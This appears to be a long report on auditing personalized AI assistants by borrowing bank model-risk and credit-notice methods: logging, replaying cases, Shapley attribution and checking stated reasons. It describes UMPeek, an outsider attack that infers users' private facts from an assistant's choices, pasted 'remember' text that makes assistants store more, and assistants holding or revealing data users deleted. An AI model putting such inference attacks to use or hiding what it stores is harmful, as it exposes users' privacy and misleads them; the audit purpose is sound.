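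The three agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving." Banks are to choose controls for these systems under their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned "in the near future" to ask for public comments on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

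The law firm Davis Polk argues that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and that many people found it too prescriptive but unclear in important places. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) predicts lower compliance costs and more freedom for banks to focus on the models that matter most. But the firm recommends that banks that depend heavily on vendors think carefully before dropping their contingency plans. Both firms advise financial institutions, which benefit from lighter supervision.

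Levin had drawn the opposite conclusion from JPMorgan's losses, and in his letter for the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs he urged regulators to limit banks' discretion over their models and promote standard ones. Specific expectations can also help a reviewer with little influence, who can warn colleagues that an examiner will ask about a missing document. But JPMorgan approved the new VaR model nine months after the 2011 guidance came out, so detailed guidance alone did not prevent the failure.

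Leaving out generative AI makes sense as a temporary measure, because detailed rules could soon be out of date. It is harder to defend as a lasting policy, since systems that change quickly most need records and repeated tests. Most assistants also fell outside the 2011 definition, because they produce text rather than quantitative estimates.

Neither version applies to an assistant company outside banking, so an auditor can borrow from both. The 2011 version is the better checklist because it specifies what to record and when to test. The 2026 version is more useful for deciding where to focus limited time, because it ties the amount of testing to the model's purpose and how much depends on it.

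### A log for replaying a case

Regulation B requires a lender to keep three records for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision: the application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice giving the lender's reasons. The period is 12 months when the applicant is a small business. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter is closed. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender may lawfully discard a file while the applicant can still sue. Regulators can add record-keeping duties in settlements, as Massachusetts did in 2025 with the student lender Earnest.

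If a computer makes the credit decision, the lender may keep only the information entered into the system, not the whole application. An assistant company should likewise save what the model processed. A copy of the user's profile is not enough, because the software may have included only a few facts from it in the request.

To replay a case, an auditor needs the user's request, the earlier part of the conversation and the following records:

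| Record | What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, since a product name can cover several | An update can look like an effect of memory |
| System prompt | The full text of the company's background instructions | One added sentence can change every answer |
| Memory items retrieved | The text added to this request, with its date and origin | The assistant may have stored a fact without using it |
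| Custom instructions | The text in force at the time | The user may have asked for the difference |
| Experiment arm | Every test group the user was in | Chance may explain the difference |
| Tools | The tools available, the calls made and the results | A bad search result can cause a bad answer |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control randomness | Different settings change how much answers vary |
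| Output | The full answer, and any text a filter removed | The user may remember it wrongly |

The company should save the text of each memory item, because a link to it may later open an edited version. It should also record whether the item came from a direct request, an inference or a pasted document, because a user may have a memory they never meant to create. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five assistants with pasted text that contained words such as "remember," as an email or personal note might. This led Copilot to store 25% more personal information and Claude to store 15% more.

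Because a model's output is partly random, the auditor should run a case many times. Suppose an assistant left out a drug warning. If 97 of 100 replays include the warning, the omission was probably a rare accident. If 90 leave it out, the auditor should look for a cause in the configuration or the user's information. The company has to keep the old model in working order, because the log is of limited use if nobody can run the version that answered.

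Someone who sends 20 requests a day would generate about 15,000 records in 25 months. A company could save full records whenever its software adds a sensitive stored fact to a medical or financial request, and keep a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, an auditor could not find problems in the requests that this rule missed.

### What outsiders can see

An outside auditor usually has no access to the company's log, but users can ask for their own data. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on this right to study ChatGPT's memory in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They analyzed records that 80 people had requested under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated to researchers. The records contained 2,050 memories from 65 of these people.

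The researchers could trace each memory to the message that triggered it. They searched those messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that," and found a request to change memory in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked, although a keyword search can miss requests in unusual wording. About 84% of the memories were based directly on what the user had said.

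GPT-4o, an AI model, classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition and 7% as containing data in its specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are approximate because when two of the researchers labeled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time on average.

The donated files included conversations, times and the model used, but Dash and colleagues do not mention system prompts, experiment arms or sampling settings. They studied how ChatGPT wrote memories, not which memories influenced later answers. An auditor with the same kind of files could show that ChatGPT had saved a user's diagnosis, but would struggle to show that the diagnosis changed a particular answer. The study also predates the memory system that OpenAI released in June 2026.

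Researchers who cannot inspect the real system can build an imitation. Dash and colleagues trained open models to extract memories as ChatGPT does, and the extracted memories were about 60% similar in meaning to ChatGPT's. An imitation this rough can help researchers choose what to test, but it cannot replace the company's records of an individual case.

Independent testers can also use synthetic users. Jarin and colleagues invented two people with unusual personal details and had them talk to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. An assistant that later repeated one of those details had almost certainly stored it from the earlier conversations. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% less information than the assistants had stored. Two profiles are too few to rank the products, but the result is reason enough not to accept a memory page as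 a complete record.

### Keeping records when users want them deleted

The GDPR and California's privacy law give people the right to have a company delete their data, unless the law requires the company to keep it. A lender can therefore refuse to delete an application during the 25 months that Regulation B requires lenders to keep it. A company that provides an AI assistant usually has no equivalent duty. If it quietly keeps full conversations after users delete them, it breaks its promise to those users and may break the law.

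Immediate deletion also has drawbacks. Someone who gets harmful advice and then clears their history may erase the only evidence before realizing they need it.

A company can reduce the conflict by splitting the log. System prompts, model versions and experiment designs contain nothing about individual users, so the company can keep them for years. Requests, answers, memory items and test group assignments do concern individuals, so the company should keep them for a short, published period and delete them earlier if the user asks. It could encrypt each user's records with a separate key and destroy the key on deletion, which makes any remaining copies unreadable. When a user complains, the company should offer to preserve the relevant records until it resolves the case.

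The assistant must not have access to the audit log, or a deleted fact could reappear in an answer. All five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested revealed some information after deletion, including details about health and self-harm. The cause is hard to establish from outside, so an auditor with internal access should check where copies remain.

Full logs for synthetic users don't create this conflict. The company can keep them indefinitely and run the same cases on every new version, but the logs cannot show what happened to a real person who complained.

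### What counts as the model

Even if the inventory needs a separate entry for each variation that requires its own testing, credit scoring doesn't need one for every applicant, because each applicant's file is an input to a shared model. Personalized assistants can mostly be divided the same way, with the trained model, system prompt, filters, tools and the software that selects memories listed in the inventory, and each user's memories and custom instructions treated as inputs.

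Some inputs act more like settings. A stored instruction such as "never mention side effects" changes every later medical answer, so an auditor should give some synthetic users similar instructions. The process that selects what to store also needs its own inventory entry and tests, because one false memory can affect months of answers.

A company with three model versions, four system prompts, two memory systems and five experiments with two arms each has 768 possible configurations, even without counting users' data. That is too many to test in depth, so the auditor could start with the most common ones and those for vulnerable users, such as a restricted mode for minors, and then add a random selection of the rest.

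### When to test again

A yearly review is too slow for a product that may change several times a month. A company should run a short, fixed set of tests after every change to the model, system prompt, memory system or tools. It should test more fully when:

- the company replaces the model or changes how it selects memories
- the assistant gains a new source of personal information, such as email
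- the product reaches a new country, language or age group
- the short tests exceed a limit that the company set in advance

The company should run the old and new versions side by side before switching, as the Federal Reserve and OCC advised for adjusted models. It should also investigate sudden improvements. If the measured difference between two groups of users halves overnight, the assistant may have become fairer, or someone may have changed the measurement. At JPMorgan, a new model produced a similar fall in measured risk without reducing the actual risk.

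User behavior can signal problems between tests. When people delete a memory, correct it or ask for a new answer, they are acting much like a bank employee who overrides a credit score. A rise in deletions after an update would be a good reason to check what the new version stores.

### Who is responsible when another company supplies the model

Many assistants run on another company's model. Suppose a clinic offers one to its patients. Neither the clinic nor the model's vendor has a complete log, because the clinic writes the system prompt and stores the memories, while the vendor controls the model and may be the only one that knows exactly which version answered.

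Under the 2011 approach, the clinic would be responsible for testing the assistant with its own patients and instructions. It could not rely only on the vendor's general test results, which would not cover, for example, how the assistant uses a patient's psychiatric history. The vendor would have to describe the model's limits and report its own tests. Their contract should require the vendor to identify the model version with every answer, give notice of changes and keep old versions available for replay. The clinic can also send the same test requests every day to catch unannounced changes.

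A company that builds both the model and the assistant has all the records but no outsider to question it, so it can hire independent testers. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks that hire outside testers to agree on the scope of the work in writing and to have someone on staff who can understand the results and follow up on them. An auditor should check whether the company's own test team can delay a release, and ask for an example of when it has.

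### Outcomes analysis without a loan default

JPMorgan could compare its VaR with actual losses at the end of each day. A company that provides an AI assistant rarely has outcomes to compare, so it has to choose a substitute for each kind of request.

Some requests, such as questions about government benefits, have a correct answer, so the company can write test cases and check whether the assistant gets them right for every synthetic user. It can also compare stored memories with the original conversations, as Dash and colleagues did, though an accurate memory can still lead to bad advice.

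For open-ended advice, the company could ask willing users a few weeks later whether they followed it and how things turned out. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, and many things besides the advice will have affected the result. A panel of doctors or career advisers could judge the answers sooner. They should not know which user received which answer, so that their views about the user do not affect their scores.

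User ratings are the easiest measure to collect but one of the least reliable. A woman who got a lower salary figure than a man, as in the experiment by Born and colleagues, might still rate the answer highly.

The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), advised banks that cannot use a key test to pay closer attention to the model's limits and make sure senior managers know about them. The managers could then restrict the model or add other controls. A company that cannot tell whether personalized medical advice helps its users could, for example, stop its assistant from using inferred traits in medical answers until the company has better evidence.

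## Finding which facts about a user changed the outcome

A complete log shows what information went into an answer, but not which piece changed the answer. Lenders face the same problem when they reject an application, because the file may hold dozens of facts and the letter gives only about four reasons. Picking the reasons is simple for a traditional scorecard, harder for a machine-learning model, and harder still for an assistant, which may answer the same request differently each time.

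### Two ways to read a scorecard

A scorecard awards points for each factor, such as payment history, and the lender approves everyone whose total reaches the pass mark. Because the score is a sum, the lender can see exactly what each factor contributed, but it still has to decide which contributions count as low.

The CFPB's official interpretation gives two example methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Under both methods, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

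Suppose the pass mark is 180 and an applicant scores 160:

| Factor | Applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 46 | 48 | 70 |
| Card balances | 38 | 42 | 50 |
| Length of credit history | 36 | 54 | 50 |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 182 | 210 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is in length of credit history (18 points) when compared with people who barely passed, and in payment history (24 points) when compared with everyone. The results differ because, in this invented population, people who barely pass tend to have flawed payment records too, and make up for them with long credit histories. A lender that gives two reasons would list length of history and card balances under the first method, and payment history and length of history under the second.

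Both letters describe the scorecard correctly, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to know what separated them from approval. Regulation B allows either method, and any other that produces substantially similar results. Since the two methods can themselves give different results, lenders have a good deal of freedom.

The interpretation requires a lender to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If a car's age decided the outcome, for example, the letter must include "age of automobile."

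When a lender uses a scorecard first and a loan officer second, its reasons for refusing an applicant must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score neither approves nor rejects the applicant and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. Assistants often have stages as well, such as a filter that can block an answer after the model has written it. An auditor should first find out which component acted, because removing memories from the model's input won't explain the outcome if the filter blocked the answer for an unrelated reason.

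### Dividing a score that does not add up

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. High card balances might hardly matter for someone with 20 years of credit history but count heavily for someone with one year, so the lender can't assign a fixed number of points to card balances.

Shapley values can avoid this problem. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. To apply them to a loan, the lender starts with a reference profile, such as an approved applicant, and replaces its values with the rejected applicant's one factor at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. A factor's effect depends on which factors changed before it, so the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages each factor's effects. These averages add up to the gap between the two scores.

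As a formula, the share of factor k is:

φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S + k) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and S is a group of factors that does not include k. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference profile's. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. With only two factors, the formula averages the effect of changing the factor first and the effect of changing it second.

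Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, turned this into a procedure for credit notices. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group features that measure much the same thing.
2. Pick a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score among the groups, using Shapley values.
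4. Give the groups with the largest shares as the reasons.

The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default. A 25% risk of default means odds of 1 to 3, or log-odds of about −1.1. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

To demonstrate the procedure, Nair and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit card customers, trained a neural network on ten features, and rejected anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%. One rejected applicant had a predicted risk of 29%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile. Length of credit history accounted for 59% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for 36%, so the reasons were easy to state.

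A second applicant, with a risk of 86%, shows why the grouping matters. Before grouping, the four largest shares of the gap were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31%), the total amount past due (29%), length of credit history (26.5%) and the number of accounts 60 days late (17%). A letter listing these four reasons would have mentioned late payments three times. After grouping, late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and length of history for 30%. These add up to more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favor.

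Without grouping, the calculation would also score people who cannot exist, such as someone with two accounts 60 days late and none 30 days late. The model's training data contains no such people, so its predictions for them are unreliable. Grouping also reduces the number of scores needed for each comparison, from 1,024 with ten separate features to 32 with five groups.

### The reference profile can change the reason

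Nair and colleagues let the lender choose the reference profile. They report that it is common to use the best or nearly the best value of every feature. Their demonstration uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which produced that 1.6% risk in a system that would have approved anyone with a risk of up to 25%.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference profile close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused someone it could have approved, so applicants need to know how they fell short of approval rather than of a perfect profile. The CFPB's first scorecard method makes the same comparison. Nair and colleagues had considered using the approved point nearest to each applicant, which would show the smallest change needed for approval. But the position of the line is only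 an estimate, and a lender would struggle to explain to customers why it compared each of them with a different profile.

Comparing a rejected applicant with people who only just passed leaves open which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, studied models that combine many small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They simulated credit records and compared each rejected applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose the 50 in two ways: at random, or by taking those the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

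Switching the comparison group from random people to similar people changed the leading reason for 32% of rejected applicants. The model's errors mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the model with the true formula behind the simulated data and kept the same comparison group, the leading reason changed for only about 7%.

One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments were the leading reason, and card debt counted slightly in the applicant's favor. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. When the applicant was compared with this group, card debt was the leading reason, and its share of the explanation was almost twice that of late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case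 because the change in reasons was unusually large.

The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet length of credit history was the second-largest reason when the applicant was compared with the random group. The simulated data was deliberately designed so that a short history was less risky for people with heavy card use, and the model had learned this pattern. A letter giving that reason would baffle the applicant, but like "age of automobile" it would describe the model correctly.

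A lender that chooses its reference profile after seeing the results can pick whichever reason is least awkward. An auditor should check that the lender fixed its rule in advance, and rerun a sample of decisions with a second reasonable reference profile. If the leading reason often changes, the reasons in the lender's letters depend heavily on a choice that applicants aren't told about.

### When two factors work together

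In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, the Shapley procedure divides the score gap correctly but still produces an unhelpful notice. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
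|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so a lender that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more, because it would remove the whole joint effect. If the card-use figure were a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

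Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a model adds a single penalty if an applicant has either a recent bankruptcy or a recent repossession, and someone has both. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still triggers the penalty, so a one-at-a-time test would score both at zero. Shapley values would assign half of the penalty to each.

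Regulation B does not specify which ranking is right, and different measures of faithfulness can also give conflicting answers. In the first example, a lender could avoid the problem by giving four reasons instead of two. An auditor can look for similar cases by calculating both columns of the table and reading the files where the resulting reasons differ.

### Rerunning a request with different facts

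The same approach works for an assistant if the auditor can edit the information that goes into a request. The auditor replaces the user's facts with a reference profile, which can be empty or contain another user's facts. An empty profile gives the memory-off baseline, which resembles the neutral score in Safeco.

The auditor first needs an outcome to count, such as whether the assistant refused or mentioned a particular warning. When the auditor removes a memory to test its effect, everything else the log records about the request should stay the same, and the software must not retrieve any new memories. If the auditor deletes the memory from the user's account, the software may retrieve another in its place, and the replacement may change the answer. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by freezing the set of retrieved memories and testing only subsets of it.

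The auditor can then change the facts in three ways:

- Removing a fact from the full set shows whether the result depended on it.
- Adding a fact to an empty memory shows whether it is enough by itself.
- Swapping a fact, for example changing an age from 71 to 41, shows whether its content matters. Any personal detail might change an answer a little, and a swap keeps the amount of detail the same.

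Auditors should change closely related facts together, as in the Wells Fargo procedure. If an assistant has stored both "has diabetes" and "takes insulin," and the auditor removes only one, the other still reveals the diagnosis.

### Three facts and 1,600 runs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to explain how to buy stock options. The assistant declines and suggests seeing a financial adviser. According to the log, it had retrieved three facts about the user: he or she is 71, was recently widowed and keeps bees. The auditor runs the request 200 times with each of the eight possible combinations of these facts, from none to all three.

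| Facts supplied | Refusals in 200 runs | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2% | 1–5% |
| Age | 10 | 5% | 3–9% |
| Widowed | 8 | 4% | 2–8% |
| Bees | 4 | 2% | 1–5% |
| Age and widowed | 64 | 32% | 26–39% |
| Age and bees | 12 | 6% | 3–10% |
| Widowed and bees | 8 | 4% | 2–8% |
| All three | 68 | 34% | 28–41% |

The last column shows how much each rate could have varied by chance. The three facts together raised the refusal rate from 2% to 34%. Of the 68 refusals with all three facts, about four would have happened without them.

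Adding only the user's age to an empty memory raises the rate by 3 points, with a margin of error of 3.6, and adding only widowhood raises it by 2 points, with a margin of 3.3. Both effects are smaller than their margins of error, so an auditor who ran only this test would conclude that neither fact matters.

Removing one fact at a time from the full set gives a very different result. Refusals fall by 30 points (±7) without the age, 28 (±7) without the widowhood, and 2 (±9) without the beekeeping, so beekeeping has no detectable effect. But the three drops add up to 60 points, while the whole gap is only 32, because this test counts the joint effect twice.

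The auditor measures the interaction directly by taking the rate with both age and widowhood, subtracting the rate with each alone, and adding back the rate with neither: 32 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 25 points, with a margin of about 8. Most of the gap comes from the combination. The Shapley shares are 16.3 points for age, 14.8 for widowhood and 0.8 for beekeeping. They add up to 32, but the auditor can't tell from them that age and widowhood matter only together.

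The most accurate reason to give this user is the combination of two stored memories, their age and their recent bereavement, which together made the assistant more likely to refuse. It would also help to tell them that deleting either memory would bring the refusal rate close to normal.

The result also depends on the reference profile. If the auditor had compared the user with a widowed beekeeper of 41, only age would have differed, and the auditor would have attributed the whole difference in outcome to it. That comparison is useful for a complaint about age discrimination, but it would hide the effect of bereavement.

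With 20 runs per combination, the margin on the 34% rate would be about 21 points, too wide to measure the effect with any precision. Halving a margin takes four times as many runs. Auditors who test many facts also need to allow for false alarms. At the usual 95% standard, a test of 40 irrelevant facts will flag about two of them by chance, so any surprising result is worth checking with a second set of runs.

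### When there are too many memories to test

Twenty retrieved memories have more than a million possible combinations. Trying each combination 200 times would take about 210 million runs, so an auditor has to test a selection.

*MemTrial* (2026), a study of AI agents that manage investment portfolios, uses a standard shortcut called a fractional factorial design. The experimenter runs a carefully chosen half of the 16 combinations of four factors and can still estimate each factor's average effect. However, each estimate is mixed with the joint effect of the other three factors, so it is reliable only if that joint effect is negligible. The effects of pairs are also mixed with one another. In the stock options example, where nearly all of the effect came from one pair of factors, the auditor would learn that some pair mattered but would need more runs to find out which one. The design is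 therefore better for narrowing down a long list of factors than for reaching a final answer.

To find memories that make an assistant fail at a task, Yang and colleagues estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, since running every order would be impossible. They prove that if two memories would each cause the same failure, removing only one has no measurable effect, even though the two share the blame equally. Bankruptcy and repossession raised the same problem, and it is likely to be common with assistants because they can store the same mistake in several forms.

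After ranking the memories, Yang and colleagues hide the most harmful one, then the two most harmful, and so on, rerunning the request each time to see whether the result improves. They tested this on ten collections of long conversations in which they had planted harmful memories. The method found 85.9% of the planted memories and restored the correct result in 82.3% of cases, 25.5 percentage points better than removing memories one at a time. These tasks had right answers, but much of the advice people seek from assistants does not. The final rerun is still worth copying in any audit because it checks that removing the supposed cause changes the result.

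### Why ordinary logs cannot settle the question

Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that a company usually cannot work out each memory's effect by comparing past requests that included it with those that did not. Such a comparison would save a large company the cost of reruns, since it would use the millions of requests already logged.

Many systems retrieve the same number of memories every time, so their logs can't show how much the memories changed the outcome. Suppose an assistant always retrieves two memories and refuses 20% of requests. It may be that it would refuse 10% with no memories and each memory adds 5 percentage points, or that it would refuse none and each memory adds 10. Both explanations fit the log, and more data won't distinguish them because the assistant never answers with any other number of memories. Similarly, if certain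 memories always appear together, the log can show at most their combined effect.

Behnam checked 14 standard tests of AI memory in 55 configurations and found that no memory's value could be determined from the logs. Common statistical methods would still have produced a number for each one. Behnam's alternative, LEDGER, gives an estimate with a margin of error where the data support one and otherwise reports "undetermined." It also varies how many memories the system retrieves and includes relevant memories that the system has rarely used. On one large set of questions, this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to about 80% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On another set, accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

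A company could make such changes in its live product, but some users would then get worse answers. Replaying logged requests with memories removed produces the same kind of variation without affecting anyone. An auditor who has only ordinary logs should report the cause as "undetermined" rather than name the memory that appears most often alongside bad answers.

### Testing a memory before it does harm

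An auditor can also test a stored fact before anyone complains. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant that would suit a vegetarian colleague. The assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian." Three weeks later, the user asks for a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant leaves out every beef dish.

To decide whether to keep a memory, ConMem writes three future requests: one that the memory should help with, one that it should not affect, and one that could expose a mistake, such as a request about a different person. The assistant answers each request with and without the memory. One AI judge, which cannot see the memory, picks the better answer. A second judges whether the memory caused the difference.

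Zhang and colleagues tested ConMem on 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth storing or not, using invented conversations as context. Its decisions matched the users' in 75.2% of cases. This is a weak result, because the users wanted to keep 72.2% of the memories, so a system that stored everything would have scored almost as well. ConMem identified only 39.3% of the memories that users did not want kept. It did worst on facts that an assistant uses in the wrong context, identifying 13% of them.

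The set of three requests is more useful to an auditor than the automatic verdict, because a test of only relevant requests would miss a diagnosis that turns up in a cover letter. Without the second judge, accuracy fell to 55%, since two answers can differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the memory.

### When the auditor cannot see the memories

All these tests require the auditor to read and change the user's stored facts. An outside auditor often cannot, and some products store a compressed profile that nobody can easily read. Researchers have tried two ways to find out what such a system stores about a person.

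*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined what an assistant had stored about its users. The study simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden facts about their skills, knowledge, past experiences, personality and preferences. The users asked the assistant for help with tasks where these facts could come up naturally, but never asked about the facts directly. A separate model then tried to reconstruct each fact from the stored memory, and an AI judge graded each attempt from 0 to 1.

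When the reconstructing model could read everything in storage, the average grade was between 0.61 and 0.62 for three memory systems. A fourth system had stored too much for the model to read at once. When the model could see only the five memories that each system's search returned, the first three averages fell to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the fourth system averaged just under 0.47. The assistant completed about 99.9% of the tasks even with no memory, so good performance doesn't indicate how much a system has stored about its users.

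The difference between storage and search also helps an auditor look for causes. A stored fact that the search did not return cannot explain the answer, so the auditor should begin with the items that went into the request and leave the rest of the store for a separate privacy check.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, a method for inferring facts about a user from only the assistant's visible choices. It is designed as an attack by an outsider whom the assistant deals with, such as a service provider. The outsider starts with an ordinary request that leaves some detail open. If a request for restaurants does not mention diet and the assistant suggests only vegetarian places, the outsider hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian. The outsider repeats the request to see whether the pattern holds, then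 asks for something different, such as catering for an event. Vegetarian catering would support the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy menu would count against it. The outsider keeps only the hypotheses that later choices support and none contradict.

Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on almost 49,000 interactions across three memory systems. It achieved an F1 score of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the true facts and avoiding false ones. Choosing each question based on the previous answers accounted for much of the improvement. On a smaller subset, UMPeek scored 0.651, but only 0.281 when it asked roughly the same number of questions in a fixed order. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with three requests per user, it averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. This last test covered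 only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had confirmed that the service had stored each of them.

These scores are high for a method with no inside access, but too low to support a finding about an individual. On the smaller subset, more than a third of the claims that UMPeek kept did not match the hidden profile. A method can also predict an assistant's choices well without identifying the facts behind them. On Amazon's service, an older attack predicted the choices about as well as UMPeek, but its F1 score for those facts was 40% as high.

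An outside auditor can use UMPeek to form suspicions and then test them with synthetic users. If an assistant seems to steer someone toward cheap products because it has inferred a low income, the auditor can create two accounts with matching histories, mention a low income in one and a high income in the other, and count how often the recommendations differ. Synthetic users also protect privacy, since running UMPeek on a real person's assistant would expose facts the person never agreed to share.

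## Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

An auditor who knows which facts changed a result can compare them with the reasons the company gave. The facts and the stated reasons can differ because a lender produces the score in one step and picks the reasons in another. If the second step is faulty, the lender can make a sound decision and still send a false explanation of it. An assistant that explains itself has the same weakness, because it writes the explanation after the answer and nothing forces it to give the real reasons.

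### Nothing false and nothing missing

The official interpretation of Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it bars a lender that uses a scoring system from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. Suppose a model rejects someone mainly because of late payments and a short time in their job. A letter that cites late payments and low income would give a false reason, while one that cites only late payments would be accurate but leave out a principal reason.

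In its 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB listed some shortcuts that do not satisfy a lender's duty to state its real reasons. A lender may not just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. If the real reason is not on Regulation B's sample form, the lender should add it and may not tick the nearest match instead. Disclosing the key factors behind a credit bureau score, as the FCRA requires, is not enough for ECOA either, since the lender may have refused the applicant for other reasons.

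### Explanations that approximate the model

Some lenders explain machine-learning models with after-the-fact methods, which examine a finished model from outside, for example by changing its inputs and seeing how the score changes. An endnote in the circular says that these explanations approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". A lender that cannot give accurate reasons for a model's decisions is not allowed to use the model to make them, and failing to understand its own system is not a defense.

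O'Shaughnessy (*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, 2023) reads the endnote as a warning that a broad class of explanation methods may break the rules. The Bureau was more lenient during the first Trump administration, when it stressed Regulation B's "built-in flexibility" and protected one company from enforcement while the company experimented with new kinds of data. O'Shaughnessy also notes that several analysts think many after-the-fact methods can comply. The endnote is compatible with that view because it bans no method and only makes the lender responsible for showing that its method works.

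The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, but lenders must still give accurate reasons. A lender can hardly be sure its reasons are accurate if it has never tested the method that produces them.

### Auto lenders that had not checked

CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published four months before the withdrawal, describes examinations of auto lenders that used machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons when a refusal was based on the model's score. They had also not validated that their procedures for selecting reasons gave accurate results.

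Examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate those procedures. The lenders then updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work. Examiners were still reviewing those reports in January 2025.

The CFPB does not name the lenders or give an example of a letter with a false reason, and it uses the plural even where a finding may concern only one company. The examiners objected that the lenders had no evidence that the reasons in their letters were correct. An auditor can raise the same objection against a company that offers an AI assistant without first finding a wrong explanation.

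The published findings do not specify which test would have satisfied the examiners. However, lenders already had a public example to copy.

### Nine sets of reasons for the same refusals

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial and open-source tools that explain credit models. It updates a 2022 study by FinRegLab, a nonprofit that researches financial technology, and Stanford's business school.

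The data came from a national credit bureau and covered people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict default. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and a small neural network used 44 inputs. A larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used 652. In pairs of one person who defaulted and one who did not, the 652-input models rated the defaulter as riskier 86% to 87% of the time, compared with 80% to 82% for the 44-input models.

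The researchers then picked 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would have rejected because it put their risk of default above 10%. For each applicant and model, every tool had to list the four inputs that drove the refusal. Five companies supplied answers, and the researchers added four more sets from open-source software.

Six of the nine sets used SHAP, software that estimates Shapley values. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores around one applicant and takes the reasons from that formula. SHAP approximates the calculation, while LIME approximates the model itself.

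Four of the SHAP sets listed the inputs that contributed most to rejection. The other two ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of its direction. A tool that does this can list something that helped the applicant, such as a long credit history, as a reason for rejecting them.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues tested the answers indirectly in two ways:

- The neighbor test looks for other applicants who match the rejected person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should reject the neighbors too.
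- The perturbation test improves the four named inputs, within the range seen in real data, and measures how far the predicted risk falls.

As a baseline, the researchers ran both tests on four inputs picked at random. The table gives the averages for the two larger models.

| Method | Neighbors the model would approve | Change in predicted risk | Rejected applicants who would now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
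| SHAP, harmful inputs only | 4% | Down 4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | Up 1 point | 3% |
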